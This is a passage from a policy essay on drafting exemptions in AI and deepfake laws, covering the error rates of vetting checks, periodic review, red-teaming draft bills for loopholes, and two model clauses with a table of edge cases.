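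Vetting has applied more widely to AI since August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Academics can now apply for ChatGPT's data on the same terms as TikTok's.

Approval in advance suits data access because researchers start without access, and waiting mainly delays their work. Journalists already have the right to publish. If they needed an official's approval to use a news exemption, the state would in effect be licensing the press, and an election they were covering might be over before they got an answer. A news exemption should therefore apply until someone successfully challenges it.

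### The cost of a good check

Even an accurate check refuses many honest people when relabellers are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people claim an exemption and that 5% of them, or 500, are relabellers. A check catches 90% of the relabellers and wrongly refuses 5% of genuine claimants. It refuses 450 relabellers and 475 genuine claimants, so more than half of the people it turns away deserved the exemption. The result depends heavily on how common relabelling is:

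| Share of claimants who are relabellers | Relabellers refused | Relabellers let through | Genuine claimants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 400 |

The check refuses more relabellers than genuine claimants only if relabellers make up more than about 5.3% of applicants. Nobody knows the share for any AI exemption. A well-known check would also deter some relabellers from applying, so genuine claimants would make up a growing share of those refused, even though the check was working.

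Allowing appeals helps. If appeals restored the exemption to 80% of the genuine claimants who were refused and 10% of the refused relabellers, only 95 genuine claimants would stay refused, but 45 more relabellers would be exempt. People without a lawyer or a university behind them are the least likely to appeal, however.

A regulator could also check only the claimants who draw complaints. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, of whom 300 are relabellers. The same check would refuse 270 relabellers and only 35 genuine claimants, but it would miss the other 200 relabellers, who drew no complaints. This works only if complaints help identify relabellers, but complaints about news outlets come mostly from political opponents. If complaints were no better than chance, the 1,000 would include about 50 relabellers, and the check would refuse 45 of them and about 48 genuine claimants.

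Whether 475 wrongful refusals are too many depends on the consequences of a refusal, as Commissioner Walther argued about Citizens United. Adding 475 labels may be acceptable if it stops 450 deceptive sites, but abandoning 475 research projects probably is not.

### Reviewing the clause and attacking the draft

Drafters can't foresee every way people will exploit an exemption, so a law needs a way to correct its exemptions. American copyright law, which forbids people to break digital locks on software and films, has one of the most regular reviews. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt. In 2015 security researchers won an exemption for testing many kinds of devices, and in 2024 the Librarian refused one for research on generative AI. The schedule keeps exemptions up to date, but people who need a new one may wait years for a decision and must argue their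 case each time.

A law that expires is riskier, because legislators may fail to replace it, as happened with Massachusetts' deepfake law. To make the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models more flexible, Hacker and colleagues suggest splitting it into separate codes on transparency, copyright and safety, so that the safety code could change as fast as the technology.

Lawmakers can also look for loopholes before they pass a bill. In computer security, a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and Yew and colleagues propose doing the same to laws. They cite an earlier exercise on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A legislature could give its draft to a few tax lawyers and ask for the cheapest arrangement that would satisfy the exemption. Their answer would be an estimate of *c*, and if it were $105, the drafters would know that the test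 was worthless.

A red team would find people the draft wrongly exempts but would probably miss those it wrongly covers, so drafters also need freelancers, satirists and small laboratories to try to qualify honestly. Yew and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole sometimes produces useful innovation, so drafters should not simply ban everything a red team finds.

### Two model clauses

The first clause below is for a disclosure rule that makes everyone who distributes a deepfake attach a prescribed label:

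> (1) A person who reports or comments on a deepfake may show it without the prescribed label if they state, in or directly beside it, that it is not authentic. (2) A person who shows a deepfake without knowing that it is one does not break this Act if someone made reasonable checks before publication and the person adds that statement within 24 hours of learning the truth. (3) Anyone who made the deepfake, or who pays to distribute it, must use the prescribed label.

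The clause does not define the press. It is of little use to someone who relabels a fake video as journalism, because using it means telling the audience that the video is fake.

The research clause is for a safety rule that makes developers assess the risks of their models, publish the results, keep the models secure and report serious incidents:

> (1) A developer that uses a model only for research need not assess it or publish the assessment results, if the developer has first filed a short research plan with the regulator. It must still keep the model secure and report serious incidents. (2) The exemption ends when anyone uses the model, or offers it to others, for any non-research purpose, including to build a model for sale. That person must first meet every duty in this Act, and the developer must hand over its records. (3) Publishing a model for other researchers does not end the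 exemption if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. (4) A person who only tests someone else's model for faults is not a developer.

Under this clause, everyone still has two duties, because a thief or an accident can cause the same harm whatever the model is for. A company that licenses a university's model becomes responsible for it even if the university keeps ownership, which closes the gap that New York's old transfer clause left.

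| Case | Result | Where the clause still errs |
|---|---|---|
| A partisan local site posts a fake confession as fact | Covered | Wrongly exempt if it pretends to have checked, then corrects within a day |
| A lone reporter debunks a fake on a personal account | Exempt with one sentence | Wrongly covered if she strongly suspects a fake but cannot yet prove it |
| An automated site reposts a fake | Covered, because nobody checked it | Wrongly exempt if it names a checker who never looked |
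| A campaign runs a fake as a paid advertisement | Covered | Wrongly covers a station that knows the advertisement is fake but has to air it |
| A spin-out sells a model that its university trained | Covered from the first sale | May ask too much of a small firm that did not do the training |
| A non-profit publishes a dataset for training AI | Outside the rule, because a dataset is not a model | Leaves out a dataset that is dangerous in itself |
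| A lab uses an unreleased model internally | Covered once the model helps to build a product | Wrongly exempt while the lab can pass the work off as basic research |
| An independent tester looks for faults in a company's model | Exempt, with no plan or institution needed | Does not stop the company from closing the tester's account |

Some of these errors are easy to fix. A law could protect the station as Connecticut's bill does, by exempting broadcasters that federal law requires to run an advertisement. It could also let the reporter say that she doubts the clip and why, instead of using the prescribed label. But a partisan site could then use the same words to spread the clip, as it can under Alabama's law, so it may be better to require the label until she is sure.

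The 24-hour period is a harder choice. A site that posts a fake the day before an election could leave it up until the polls close. Shortening the period to three hours in the last week of a campaign would help, but it would also penalize a reporter who missed the deadline because she was asleep or on a plane. Still, an uncorrected fake at that point would hurt voters more than a small fine would hurt her, and a court could excuse a delay she could explain.

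The lab's internal model is the most serious case, because the lab gains the most from the exemption and outsiders see the least. A regulator can compare the research plan with what the lab does, such as how many employees use the model and whether code it writes ends up in products. Only the lab has records of this, so requiring a plan works only if the regulator can demand those records without first proving that the exemption does not apply.
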